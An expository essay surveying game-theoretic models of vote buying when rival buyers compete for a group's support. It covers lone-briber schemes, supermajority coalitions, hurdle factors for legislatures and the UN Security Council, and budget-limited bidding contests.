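# Competing buyers of political support as a limit on any single briber

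## Buying a coalition's members, with and without a rival buyer

Economists and political scientists use the term "vote buying" broadly, to mean offering money or favours to members of a group in return for their support on a collective decision. The group may be a legislature, an electorate, a company's shareholders or an alliance of states. Much of the research is about how cheaply an outsider can get the decision it wants, which depends largely on whether someone with the opposite aim can also pay.

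Here a buyer is anyone who offers money or favours for support, and the courted group is the people or states it approaches. The group's decision rule sets how many members must agree. A blocking coalition is a set of members large enough to stop a decision by refusing to support it. In a committee of three, any two members can block a decision under majority rule, and any one can under unanimity. A buyer who wants the decision to pass therefore needs to win over only enough of the coalition to leave the rest too few to block. A member is pivotal when its choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. Whether members expect to be pivotal greatly affects what they charge.

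### What a lone buyer pays

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows why bribing several people may not cost more than bribing one. For example, three neighbours might jointly own a green space that a developer wants to buy for very little and cover with houses. The sale needs two yes votes and would leave each neighbour worse off by the same amount, say 10. A single owner facing that loss would want at least 10 to agree.

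The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus 10 if the vote turns out to be pivotal. If neighbours B and C vote the same way, A's vote doesn't change the outcome, so A gains a penny by voting yes. If B and C split, A's yes vote carries the sale, but the extra 10 covers the 10 that A loses from it, and A still gains the penny. B and C face the same choice, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then pivotal, and the developer pays only three pennies for a sale that costs the neighbours 30 in total. Talking it over beforehand does not help them, since each would still gain by voting yes afterwards. A unanimity rule would help, because every yes vote would then be pivotal.

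Offers this complicated are awkward to make, especially in secret. Dal Bó finds that if the developer can pay only for yes votes, or only if the sale goes through, she must spend about 20 to be certain of winning. That fully compensates two neighbours and leaves the third with nothing.

Even plain offers can cost less than this when members expect the bill to pass. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, imagine five legislators and a bill that needs three votes. If the bill passes, voters punish the whole legislature and each member loses 10, however he voted. If it fails, each member who voted yes loses 5. An autocrat who bore the whole loss of 50 would want at least 50 to pass the bill. But a legislator who expects the bill to pass also expects to lose 10 regardless of his vote, so he sells it for almost nothing.

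If the bill is worth 14 to the lobbyist, he cannot afford to pay three members 5 each, so either everyone refuses or everyone expects the bill to pass and sells for almost nothing. If it is worth 80, he could pay the 15, and Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that the bill must pass at a price near zero. That conclusion seems a little strong, because it requires the legislators to keep expecting passage after the lobbyist lowers his offer from 5. If the lower offer made them doubt that the bill would pass, the price would return to 15. At either price, they collect much less than the 50 they lose. A party leader can raise the price by coordinating refusals or selling the votes as a block.

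In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2021) show that a buyer can pay almost nothing by approaching members one at a time and promising each a payment for their vote if the policy passes. Suppose the developer would gain 25 from the sale. If A turns her down, she can still pay B and C 10 each and come out ahead, so A's refusal would only delay the sale. This makes A "dispensable", in Chen and Zápal's term, and a patient A settles for almost nothing. The developer then needs one more vote and has two neighbours left to try, so B is dispensable too. If she has to make all her offers at once, she pays 20 again.

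These results offer one explanation of why politicians often sell favours for a tiny fraction of what the favours are worth, a puzzle called the "Tullock paradox" after the economist Gordon Tullock. Rasmusen and Ramseyer cite the Georgia legislators who sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000 in the 1790s and took bribes of about $1,000 each. Other explanations include the legal risk to the briber and the chance that a later legislature will undo the deal, so a low bribe is weak evidence that members thought their votes did not matter.

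### A rival's counter-offer

Now suppose a conservation trust wants the green space left alone, and can approach the neighbours after the developer has made her offers.

The three-penny scheme fails if the trust offers A and B two pennies each to vote no. When A's vote is not pivotal, A gets two pennies for voting no and one for voting yes. When it is pivotal, a yes vote brings A the developer's 10 and a penny but also a loss of 10, for a net gain of one penny, while a no vote still brings two. The same is true for B, so both vote no and the trust stops the sale for four pennies.

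The higher offer also fails. Suppose the developer offers A and B slightly more than 10 each to vote yes. C already opposes the sale, so the trust needs only one of them. If the trust offers A a penny more than the developer does, A will vote no whatever A expects the others to do. If A expects to be pivotal, a few pennies are enough, because the developer's payment barely covers A's loss. So the trust can defeat offers totaling about 20 by paying at most about 10. The developer still owes B, who voted yes as agreed.

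Dal Bó likewise notes that costless capture disappears once there is more than one buyer. But he adds that it can survive if rivals must choose whether to enter and entry has any cost. A plausible reason is that a rival that expects to be outbid gains nothing by entering, so even a small cost deters it. A potential rival then protects a courted group much less than one that actually bids. The group also cannot count on having a rival bidder. Chen and Zápal cite research by Baumgartner and Leech which found that only one side lobbied on about a fifth of the issues they examined.

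When a rival appears, who wins, what the winner pays, who receives the money and whether the coalition survives are separate questions. In the case just described, the trust wins, paying at most about 10, and the coalition survives. A gets that money, B gets a similar sum from the losing developer, and C gets nothing, although the trust could not have won so cheaply without C's opposition. If the developer had foreseen all this and offered A and B more than the trust was prepared to match, she would have won and the coalition would have broken despite the rival, but A and B would have been well paid because the rival had raised their price.

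A model can show what follows from a given order of offers, form of payment and set of motives. An experiment can show whether people bid as the model predicts, or what changes when the experimenter relaxes one of its assumptions. Records of real contests show what buyers paid and what they got, but seldom show the offers that a rival considered and never made.

### Four distinctions that change the result

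The buyer who moves last sees the other's offers and can target the member who is easiest to win back. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) set out the standard model of this situation, in which members care about how they vote. Suppose each neighbour needs 10 to make up for voting yes, whatever the outcome, and the trust would spend up to 12 to stop the sale. If the developer moves first and buys just two votes, the trust has to win back only one of them. She must therefore offer each of the two neighbours about 22, which is 10 to make up for the vote and 12 to match the most the trust would spend. She pays 44 in total, compared with 20 if she had no rival. The trust sees that it cannot win and spends nothing, so anyone who looked only at the payments would conclude that the developer had no rival. The paper's best-known result is that buying a supermajority, a coalition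 larger than the rule requires, can be cheaper than buying only the votes required.

The assumption that the buyers move in a fixed order is open to dispute. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) quote the economists Grossman and Helpman, who ask what would stop the other side from approaching the legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder answer that a new bill has to beat the status quo, so its backers must build a coalition first and its opponents can then attack it. That fits a legislature fairly well, but it fits other settings less clearly. Without a fixed order, the predictions are less precise. For one contest over three legislators with simultaneous offers, Fehrler and Schneider computed 56 equilibria, in which the buyers randomise their bids.

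A buyer can offer a member an up-front payment for their vote, owed whatever the outcome, or an outcome promise, owed only if the buyer's side wins, however the member voted. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) compares the two using the same three voters. Voters 1 and 2 prefer party X to party Y, by 3.1 and 2.1, and voter 3 prefers Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y. The parties take turns bidding in whole units and can only raise their offers.

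With outcome promises, the bidding naturally centers on voter 2, whose support Y can gain most cheaply. Y promises 3. X responds with 1, which is enough because the voter already prefers X. Y raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so it gives up. X wins and pays 2.

With up-front payments, Y offers 1 per vote. If X bid, Y would go to 2 and X could not keep up, but X would still have to pay for a vote that hadn't helped it. So X never bids, and Y wins by paying 1 each for two votes, although two of the three voters prefer X. The winner pays 2 in total in both versions only because the smallest coin is so large. With smaller coins, Y's up-front bill shrinks towards zero, while X's promise stays at about 2. The prospect of losing money on a failed bid keeps X out, a feature shared by other contests in which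 losers still pay their bids.

With a lone buyer, the comparison between promises and up-front payments is reversed. In Chen and Zápal's model, promises buy votes for almost nothing when they work, while up-front payments can cost a substantial amount. Suppose the developer's gain is 15. With promises she fails, because A holds out for 10 and the remaining 5 is too little to make B dispensable. With cash, she pays A the 10 up front. That money is spent whether or not she succeeds, so she still stands to gain the full 15 from winning. She could now afford to buy C instead of B, so B sells for almost nothing. The two papers are not quite parallel, since Chen and Zápal's promises also require the member to sell the vote. Still, a conclusion about the form of payment with one buyer can't be assumed to hold with two.

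Dekel and colleagues' up-front result also has a weakness when the group is small. They assume that voters sell to the highest bidder without considering whether their own votes might be decisive. They defend this assumption for large electorates, where a few people voting at random make any one vote very unlikely to decide the election. In a committee of three, voters 1 and 2 might each see that X needs them both and turn down Y's offer of 1.

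**Willingness to pay or budget.** Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would spend to win, and its budget is the most it can spend. Whichever is lower limits its bidding. Dekel and colleagues show that their results still hold when budgets are the lower limit. In the up-front contest, the buyer with the larger budget wins, again at a negligible price. A budget can matter even when most of it goes unspent. The developer who gained 25 got her votes for almost nothing because A knew she could pay B and C 20 if she had to. With only 15 to spend, she could not make that threat and the cheap deal would fail, as Chen and Zápal point out for the general case.

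A buyer who pays per vote may owe money even when the proposal fails, so it needs its own funds, as Dal Bó notes. If the buyer instead promises to pay after winning, it can use the proceeds. A rival with much at stake but little cash may therefore compete well by making promises but hardly at all by paying up front.

The three-penny scheme worked because the neighbours cared whether the houses were built but not how they themselves voted. Dal Bó also considers members who lose something by voting yes, as legislators do when their constituents read the roll call. If each neighbour loses 4 by voting yes, on top of the 10 each loses if the sale goes through, the developer's cheapest scheme costs about 12 instead of three pennies. She can still ensure that no single vote is decisive, but she has to compensate all three neighbours for voting yes. Rasmusen and Ramseyer expect, for similar reasons,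 that better-informed voters will make their representatives more expensive to bribe.

When two buyers compete, members who care about how they themselves vote lean toward the buyer they agree with, and the other buyer has to pay enough extra to overcome that preference. Members who care only about the outcome, and doubt that they can affect it, will vote for whichever side offers a penny more.

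## Models of two buyers who each bid once, in turn

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a group decides by majority vote whether to replace the status quo with a new policy. One buyer backs the new policy and another opposes it, and each makes offers only once. The backer moves first and offers each member a sum for a yes vote. The opponent sees these offers and then makes its own for no votes. The members vote, and each buyer pays those who voted its way, whether or not it won.

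Members in this model care about how they vote, so each adds the value of voting the way they prefer to the money offered for that vote, and compares the total with the other buyer's offer. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008) point out in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* that members then have no reason to think about what the others will do. Only the buyers have to plan ahead, and they can do so reliably because votes are public and each buyer knows what the members want and how much its rival would spend.

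The opponent will buy votes if it can break the majority for less than winning is worth to it. The backer can work this out in advance, so it makes offers only if it can afford to make every possible way of breaking the majority too expensive. Otherwise it offers nothing, because it would have to pay members who voted yes even though the bill lost. When the backer offers nothing, the opponent pays only if it needs the votes of some members who lean towards yes. So at most one buyer pays in any contest, and the backer wins whenever it makes offers.

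### Why the first mover buys votes it does not need

Suppose there are seven members, so a bill needs four votes, and the opponent would spend up to 60 to stop it. Members who get nothing from the backer vote no. If the backer buys exactly four votes, the opponent has to win back only one of them, so the backer must pay each of the four members 60, for a total of 240.

A fifth vote makes the whole coalition cheaper. The opponent now has to win back two members, so the backer only needs to ensure that any two of its five would cost 60 together. It can pay them 30 each, or 150 in total. With six members the opponent must win back three, and the backer can pay 20 each, or 120. With all seven it must win back four, and the backer can pay 15 each, or 105. (A trivial extra payment settles ties.)

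Unequal payments would waste money. Suppose the backer spent the same 150 on five members but gave one 50 and the others 25 each. The opponent would ignore the expensive member and buy two of the others for 50. To prevent this, the backer would have to raise the four smaller payments to 30 each, and it could then cut the largest to 30 without risk.

The same argument works for any number of members. If the rival has to win back j members, the cheapest j must cost it at least 60 together, or 60/j each on average. Every other coalition member costs at least as much as these, so the average over the whole coalition is also at least 60/j. Paying each member exactly 60/j achieves this minimum. Setting offers this way, so that every bought member costs the rival the same to buy back, is called levelling.

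If each member leans towards the opponent and needs 19.5 just to make up for voting yes, buying k members costs k × (60/(k − 3) + 19.5).

| Members bought | Members the opponent must win back | Cost with no bias | Cost with a bias of 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 240 | 318 |
| 5 | 2 | 150 | 247.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 120 | 237 |
| 7 | 4 | 105 | 241.5 |

A coalition of six members is now the cheapest. The sixth member costs an extra 19.5 but saves 30 on protecting the coalition, while a seventh would save only 15. Fehrler and Schneider used this case to test the model with students. They allowed only whole-number offers, which brings the cost to 238.

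The cheapest coalition gets larger as the opponent's purse grows. If the opponent would spend only 12, a fifth vote would cost the backer 19.5 and save only 18, so the backer stops at four votes and pays 126. In a seven-member group, the backer does best when the number of members the opponent must win back is roughly the square root of 3 × purse/bias. Quadrupling the purse therefore only about doubles this number.

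Payments to members also rise with the opponent's purse until passing the bill would cost the backer more than the bill is worth to it, and then they fall to zero. If the bill is worth 300 to the backer and the bias is 19.5, the backer pays 237 against a purse of 60 and just over 299 against a purse of 93. Against a purse of 94 it would have to pay 301, so it offers nothing. The members then vote no, as they would have done without any offers, and neither side pays them.

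Groseclose and Snyder conclude that bare majorities should be rare, which seems right for a large group of similar members. With 101 members, buying one vote beyond a bare majority saves the first buyer 25 times the opponent's entire budget, so only an enormous bias would make it a bad purchase. But a large bought majority doesn't mean there was a rival buyer. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) find that when members vote simultaneously, even a lone buyer who wants to be certain of passing its proposal may have to bribe at least 50% more members than the voting rule requires.

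### Paying members who already agree

The conclusion about bare majorities is weaker when some members already support the bill. Suppose three of the seven members lean towards yes by 12.5 and the other four lean towards no by 19.5. An opponent willing to spend only 12 can't afford to turn any of the supporters. The backer needs one more vote and gets it by paying one of the reluctant members 31.5, which covers the member's bias of 19.5 and matches the opponent's 12.

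Buying a second reluctant vote wouldn't help the backer here. The opponent would have to win back both bought members, so protecting each would take 6 instead of 12. The total would still be 12, and the backer would also have to cover another bias of 19.5. The savings in the earlier example came from cutting payments to members the opponent didn't need to win back, and here there are no such payments to cut.

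An opponent willing to spend 60 could turn all three supporters for 37.5. The backer's cheapest response is to build a coalition of six, paying each supporter 7.5 and each of three reluctant members 39.5, for a total of 141. The opponent would then have to pay 20 to turn any member. The supporters' payments buy no new votes, but without them the opponent could break the coalition. Groseclose and Snyder call a coalition "flooded" if the buyer pays everyone in it.

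Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when the cheapest coalition is a bare majority and when it includes everyone. He also produced a counterexample to a 1996 proposition by Groseclose and Snyder, which gave a condition that had to hold whenever a bare majority was cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted that the proposition was wrong and repaired it by assuming that the winning coalition is not flooded. The example suggests why flooded and unflooded coalitions need separate treatment. In a flooded coalition, an extra vote can lower the payment to every member, including the existing supporters, while in an unflooded one it can lower only some payments.

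The error did not affect the reason for buying a supermajority. A more general worry was that Groseclose and Snyder treated the legislature as a continuum, which describes a small committee poorly. Dippel (2012) showed in *Groseclose and Snyder in finite legislatures* that their key propositions hold for finite groups, and that Banks's treatment depended on restricting some parameters.

### The hurdle factor

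When members don't mind how they vote, the amount the backer needs to guarantee a win depends only on the rival's budget and the voting rule. In the seven-member group, the backer needs 105 to beat a rival with 60, or 1.75 times as much. Myerson and Diermeier studied vote buying in which this ratio, the hurdle factor, varies with the rules of each chamber in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (1999). Young had already made the same calculation in *Lobbying and Campaigning with Applications to the Measure of Power* (1977) and called the resulting payments a "defensive equilibrium".

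To be safe, the backer must make every blocking coalition cost at least the opponent's purse. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, write this as a linear program that minimizes total payments while keeping the sum paid to each blocking coalition at or above the purse. With three members under majority rule, any two can block. If the purse is W and the payments are a, b and c, then a + b, a + c and b + c must each be at least W. Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3W, so the total must be at least 1.5W. Paying each member W/2 meets all three conditions at that total, so the hurdle factor is 3/2.

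In a group of n members with equal votes, the factor is n divided by the size of the smallest blocking coalition. In a 101-member body under majority rule, 51 members can block, so the factor is 1.98. In a 100-member body that needs 67 votes, 34 can block, so the factor is 2.94. Under unanimity, any member can block alone, so the backer has to pay each member the opponent's entire purse, and the factor is n.

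Young applied this to US presidential elections by treating the states as members with unequal votes. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, so a party would need about twice its rival's money (538/270) to guarantee a win. He noted that the Republicans outspent the Democrats by roughly that much in 1952, 1956 and 1968, and won each time. But his figures also include spending by labour committees, which he assumed mostly supported Democrats. Adding it to the Democratic total lowers Republican spending to between 1.4 and 1.7 times Democratic spending. So under the model, the Republicans probably could not have guaranteed any of these victories.

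The form of payment can change the factor. Suppose the opponent has 12 to spend in a three-member group, but each buyer must give the same amount to everyone it pays. The backer can offer two members 6 each. The opponent then needs one of these two and the third member, and it must pay both the same, so it has to spend 12. The backer therefore spends only as much as the opponent has, instead of 18. Indivisible payments can raise the factor. If the opponent has a single cabinet post to give away, the backer can't promise each member half a post. It needs two posts, assuming that a member with equal offers stays with the backer.

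Le Breton and colleagues also consider members who care about the outcome instead of their own vote. Suppose each of the three would gain 1 if the bill passed, and the opponent again has 12. The opponent must turn two members who know that their votes are decisive, so it has to beat the backer's offer to each and also make up for the 1 each would lose if the bill failed. The backer can therefore pay each member 5 instead of 6, which reduces its total spending from 18 to 15.

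If each member would gain 3, the same reasoning suggests payments of only 3 each, or 9 in total. But the opponent can then defeat the bill more cheaply by offering all three slightly more than 3 to vote no. If all three accept, no single vote is decisive, so nobody needs compensation for losing the bill. To stop this, the backer must spend at least 12 in total, however much the members want the bill. This is the developer's three-penny scheme, now used by the last mover. The scheme depends on the members settling on the worst result for the backer. Two of them could instead vote yes, each knowing that their vote was needed, and the bill would pass.

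### When several chambers must agree

If a bill needs the consent of two separate chambers, the chambers' hurdle factors are added together. The opponent needs to break the majority in only one chamber and can spend its whole budget there, so the backer must protect each chamber against the whole budget. Two large chambers under majority rule therefore have a combined factor of about 4. A president with an absolute veto is in effect a chamber with one member and adds 1 to the total.

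Young treated the US federal government as a buyer whose salaries protect officials from bribery, because an official who takes a bribe risks losing the job. To protect a bill against a briber with $1 million, the government would have to pay each representative about $4,600, the vice-president and each senator about $19,600, and the president about $333,000. The total is 4.3 times the briber's budget. The House and Senate each account for about twice the budget. The president accounts for only a third of it, because a briber who bought the president would have to spend the other two-thirds on the 34 senators needed to stop Congress from overriding the veto.

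Representatives earned $44,600 in 1976. Young calculated that this would be enough to protect against a briber with $9.7 million, provided that the government raised other salaries in proportion. Senators would then earn about $190,000 and the president about $3.2 million. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that a bribed official would certainly lose the salary. If only one bribed official in ten loses the job, the salary provides about a tenth as much protection.

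Myerson and Diermeier study a chamber that can choose its internal rules to increase what buyers pay its members. A higher hurdle brings in more money from each bill whose backer can still afford it, but prices some backers out. They find that a second chamber or a presidential veto encourages a chamber to add internal veto players or supermajority rules, while a single chamber has an incentive to delegate power to a leader.

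For example, suppose the share of backers who can afford a total hurdle of x is 1/x². A chamber acting alone with a hurdle of h collects h from each bill whose backers can afford it. Its average across all bills is h/h², which is largest when h is at its minimum of 1, the hurdle when one leader decides everything. If another chamber already has a hurdle of 2, the average becomes h/(h + 2)², which is largest when h is 2. If the other hurdles add up to 3, the best choice is 3, which is roughly a two-thirds rule. The best hurdle rises because raising it drives away a smaller proportion of backers when they already face a high hurdle elsewhere. With a different distribution of backers, the chamber might choose differently.

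### When the opponent must move first

If the backer commits its money first, it must make every blocking coalition too expensive for the opponent, whereas an opponent that moves first must make every winning coalition too expensive for the backer. In a majority-rule group with an odd number of members, the smallest winning and blocking coalitions are the same size, so either buyer faces the same hurdle when it moves first. Under other voting rules, the hurdles can be very different.

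Le Breton and colleagues use the United Nations Security Council to show the effect of its voting rules, though they don't claim that lobbies actually buy these votes. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. A backer moving first would have to pay each permanent member as much as the opponent's whole purse. Any seven of the ten other members can also block a resolution together, so the backer would have to pay each of the ten a seventh of that purse. This gives a hurdle factor of 5 + 10/7, or about 6.43. If the opponent moves first, it can divide a sum equal to the backer's purse among the permanent members, and the factor is 1.

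Weakening the veto would make blocking more expensive. If a resolution needed nine votes including only three permanent members, an opponent moving first would need 5/3 of the backer's purse. In Young's federal example, a buyer protecting the status quo needs about 1.75 times the purse of a briber trying to pass a bill, while a buyer protecting a bill needs 4.3 times the purse of a briber trying to block it. The cheapest way to protect the status quo pays representatives nothing, because every way of passing a law also requires the Senate's approval, and a dollar spent there buys slightly more protection.

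The order of moves also affects which members get the money. Young describes a New York City board on which three members had four votes each and five had two. A measure needed 12 of the 22 votes to pass. If its backer had $6,000, an opponent moving first could block it by paying just over $500 per vote, or about $11,000 in total, so each member's payment would be proportional to their votes.

Members with more votes don't always receive larger payments, though. In an example that Le Breton and colleagues take from the game theorist Kopelowitz, six members have 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 votes, and a measure needs 14. An opponent moving first can protect the status quo at the lowest possible cost by giving half the backer's purse to each of the members with 5, 5 and 3 votes. The member with 4 votes gets nothing. Any coalition with 14 votes must include at least two of the three paid members, so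 the backer would have to spend its entire purse to match their payments. Another set of payments costs the same and includes the member with 4 votes, so the model doesn't determine who gets paid in this case.

### Whether anyone really has the last move

Grossman and Helpman object to a fixed order of moves. Groseclose and Snyder answer that a new bill has to build a majority before anyone needs to attack it. They add that some coalitions have to survive several sessions of a legislature, which gives opponents more chances to counterattack. This is good reason to think that the opponent can often bid after the backer, but weaker reason to think that the opponent's bid is final. A backer who can respond before the vote, or bring back a defeated bill, can bid again.

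The objection matters less when one buyer is much richer than the other. A buyer who spends enough to clear the hurdle wins whether its rival bids later, at the same time or without seeing the offers. For this reason, Young's calculation does not need a fixed order. In a 101-member body under majority rule, a backer with more than about twice the opponent's money can guarantee a win, and one with less than about half cannot prevent the opponent from doing so. Between these limits, the buyer who moves last wins. Under a two-thirds rule, the order decides the result when the backer has from about 0.67 to 2.94 times the opponent's money. On the Security Council, the range is 1 to 6.43. So in contests between buyers with similar resources, the prediction depends heavily on an assumed order of bidding that may not hold.

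If both sides bid at once, there is usually no stable pair of offers. When the backer spends enough to deter the opponent, the opponent does best to offer nothing. But if the opponent offers nothing, the backer would rather spend less, and then the opponent gains by bidding. The buyers therefore have to randomise their offers.

Fehrler and Schneider calculated the effect of simultaneous offers in a group of three members with almost no bias, where the bill is worth 25 to the backer and stopping it is worth 2 to the opponent. A backer that moves first pays 5 and wins for certain. With simultaneous offers, it offers 1 each to all three members a quarter of the time and to only two of them otherwise, an average total of 2.25, and still wins at least 96% of the time. When the members have a bias of 4.5 towards the status quo, switching to simultaneous offers reduces the backer's expected total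 from 14 to 11, and it wins about 98% of the time.

Moving first therefore costs the backer more than twice as much as bidding simultaneously when the members have almost no bias, and about a quarter more when their bias is stronger. It also slightly raises the backer's chance of winning. In both examples, the backer values winning far more than the opponent does, so the results offer little evidence about evenly matched buyers. If each buyer can keep answering the other's latest offer, as Dekel and colleagues assume, the last-mover advantage disappears.

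## Models of buyers who keep raising their offers within a budget

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the last mover has an advantage because no one is allowed to answer its offers. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky dropped this restriction. In their legislature game, buyers X and Y take turns making up-front offers for members' votes. Each buyer sees every earlier offer and can raise its own but never lower or withdraw them. The bidding ends when two rounds pass without a change. Dekel and colleagues set out the game in a 2004 working paper and added a small cost of bidding in the version they published in 2009.

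Each buyer has a fixed budget, and only offers that have not been outbid count against it. If buyer X offers a member 55 and buyer Y outbids X, X can offer that 55 to someone else. Members care about how they vote, as in Groseclose and Snyder's model.

### Counting the money a rival gets back

Buying the cheapest available majority at every turn can lose, as an example from Dekel and colleagues shows. Members A and B each prefer X's side by 0.5, and member C prefers Y's side by 30.5. X has 100 to spend and Y has 80, in whole units. Y opens by offering 55 to A and 25 to C, which gives it a majority. X already has B, so it needs to win either A or C.

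X can win A by matching Y's offer of 55, because A leans toward X, while C would cost 56. But once X has bought A, Y gets its 55 back and offers it to B. X has 45 left, which isn't enough to buy B at 55 or C at 56, so X loses.

If X buys C instead, it pays one unit more, but Y gets back only 25, and the rest of Y's money is committed to its offer to A. Y would need 26 to win C back, so it can only offer B up to 25. X matches that, having spent at most 81, and Y has no winning reply.

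X should therefore add the price it pays for a member to the money Y gets back when X buys that member. The total is 110 for A (55 + 55) and 81 for C (56 + 25). In general, if Y has offered a member p and the member prefers X's side by u, X must pay about p − u and Y gets back p, for a total of 2p − u. Because p counts twice in this total and u only once, a preference worth $1 to a member helps a buyer only as much as 50 cents in its budget.

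The main result is that, when both budgets are large enough, X wins if its budget plus half of the members' total preference for its side exceeds Y's budget. Preferences for Y count as negative. In the example, the members prefer Y by 29.5 in total. Half of that is 14.75, less than X's budget lead of 20, so X wins.

The result is only approximate. The exact conditions in the working paper guarantee that X wins if its lead is at least 32, and that Y wins if X's lead is at most 12.5. A lead of 20 falls between these thresholds, so the example illustrates the strategy but doesn't follow from the theorem. The gap between the thresholds is wide because C's preference is so different from the others', and it almost disappears when all members have the same preference.

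A strong minority preference can outweigh both a majority and a larger budget. Suppose voters A and B each prefer X's side by 10, C prefers Y's by 60, and X has 200 to Y's 190. Under Dekel and colleagues' conditions, Y wins. Y can open by offering 110 to A and 80 to C. If X takes A back for just over 100, Y moves the 110 to B. Buying B would also cost X just over 100, but X has slightly less than 100 left. If X instead buys C for just over 140, Y moves the 80 to B. Buying B would then cost X just over 70, but X has less than 60 left.

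The exact conditions can fail when a budget is small. Suppose Y has no money and the members prefer its side by 10, 20 and 30. X can win with 30.2 by paying 10.1 and 20.1 to the first two members, yet the exact conditions would predict that Y wins. The half weight depends on the rival getting money back, which can't happen when the rival has no money.

### A rival who decides the winner without raising the price

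In equilibrium the losing buyer makes no offers. If it bid, the winner would buy the cheapest majority and leave the loser paying for at least one useless vote. The small cost of bidding also discourages offers that would be safe only because the loser expects the winner to outbid them. The winner therefore pays only what a majority costs when nobody bids against it.

Y therefore wins the contest between 200 and 190 by paying A or B just over 10, the same amount it would have paid if X had no money.

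The rival's budget can still decide who wins. Suppose three members each prefer X's side by 0.5, and Y has 30. If X has no money, Y buys two votes for 1 each. If X has 90, Y stays out because it knows it would lose, and X wins without paying anything. The members get the result they prefer, but two of them miss the payment of 1 that Y would have made if X had no money. If X had to commit its offers first and could not respond to Y, it would have to spend 43.5 to be safe.

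The difference is larger in a full-sized legislature. Suppose 101 members each prefer the status quo by 1, and the bill's opponent has 500. If the backer can keep responding to the opponent's offers, it needs a budget of about 551 but spends only about 51. If it must move first and cannot reply, it must spend about 1,091. In the game with replies, the opponent's 500 raises the budget the backer needs by 500 but does not increase what the members receive.

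The low price depends on the buyers knowing each other's limits. Dekel and colleagues show that in a general election the price stays low even if the buyers are slightly uncertain about how much the other side values winning. But with a single seller and up-front bids, they find an equilibrium under uncertainty in which the seller receives substantial payments on average, and the losing buyer may also pay a lot. They expect something similar with many voters. The model also requires binding offers that both buyers can see, which seems a poor description of secret bribery. X could not have chosen correctly between A and C without knowing what Y had offered each of them.

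Dekel and colleagues point out that voting shares usually trade at about the same price as non-voting shares, which suggests that votes are cheap. They also cite Anderson and Tollison's claim that payments were small when vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States, before the secret ballot. Both patterns fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because a lone buyer can also get votes for almost nothing.

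### Why outcome promises raise the price

In Dekel and colleagues' general-election version, voters care only about who wins, and the price buyers pay up front for votes is again negligible. When buyers promise payments that depend on the outcome, the winner usually has to promise about as much as the loser was prepared to spend, adjusted for voters' preferences.

Suppose four of five voters prefer party X, by 9, 6, 4 and 2, and the fifth prefers Y. Y needs two of X's supporters, and the cheapest two cost 6 (4 plus 2). With outcome promises, Y can win only if its limit exceeds X's by about 6. If Y's limit is 50 and X's is 30, Y wins and promises about 36 (30 plus 6). If the limits are reversed, X wins and promises about 24 (30 minus 6). With up-front payments, the party with the limit of 50 would win in both cases and pay only a few of the smallest units of money.

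The promises go to the voters who lean towards X by 4 and 2, because they are the cheapest to sway. The voter who prefers X by 9 could prefer it by 900 without changing the result. The model does not determine how the two cheaper voters divide the money. The parties might bid against each other for only one of them, or spread their offers across both.

The price differs because a losing party never has to keep its promises. It can keep bidding up to its limit, and the winner has to match it. Dekel and colleagues compare this to an English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder drops out and only the winner pays. They compare up-front buying to an all-pay auction, in which the loser pays too. The second comparison isn't exact, since the winner pays for a bare majority of the votes and the loser pays for the rest.

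The higher price depends on the loser making promises. If both parties know who will win, the loser gains nothing by bidding, so there is also an equilibrium in which it offers nothing and the winner pays nothing. Dekel and colleagues rule this out by making each party's limit uncertain and keeping only strategies that would still be best if each party learned the other's true limit. A party that might win then has reason to keep bidding up to its limit.

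This is a reasonable argument for an open contest, but it is weaker when one side is obviously much richer. Even a small cost of bidding would give a reason to stay out to a party that is certain to lose. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that adding such a cost would complicate their results for promises.

Outcome promises can raise the price even when the winner pays up front. In the earlier contest between budgets of 90 and 30, Y could promise each member 10 if its side won. X would then have to pay two members 10 each instead of nothing. Dekel and colleagues show that allowing such promises alongside up-front payments never changes which buyer wins, so here the promises only transfer money from the winner to the members.

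### What sets each buyer's limit

The legislature model assumes that each buyer values winning at least as much as its whole budget, so only the budgets limit the bidding. Comparing budgets therefore predicts the winner only if both buyers are willing to spend everything to win.

A buyer's limit may also depend on the form of payment, since a winner can pay for its promises out of the proceeds. Dekel and colleagues warn against assuming that the same budget applies to promises and up-front payments. If parties borrow to pay up front, lenders may finance only the side they expect to win, which could increase an existing advantage.

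The contest can reflect voters' preferences better if voters fund the buyers. Dekel and colleagues describe a game in which voters take turns adding to either side's budget before the vote buying starts. When voting preferences are negligible, the side whose supporters have more at stake in total ends up with more money and wins. Taking turns matters because a voter may see that her side will lose unless she gives. Without turns, many people would leave the giving to others, which Dekel and colleagues expect would favour small groups of wealthy people or close-knit organisations.

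### Simultaneous offers as a Colonel Blotto game

If neither buyer can see the other's offers before choosing its own, the contest resembles the Colonel Blotto game. Two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and the player who commits more to a battlefield wins it. In vote buying, the battlefields are the members. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, trace the game to work by Émile Borel in 1921.

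Suppose each buyer has 12 to divide among three members with no preferences. If X offers each member 4, Y can offer two of them 6 each and win. If X offers 6, 6 and 0, Y can win with 7, 0 and 5. Y can beat any fixed division by ignoring the member with X's largest offer and outbidding X for the other two, whose offers total at most 8.

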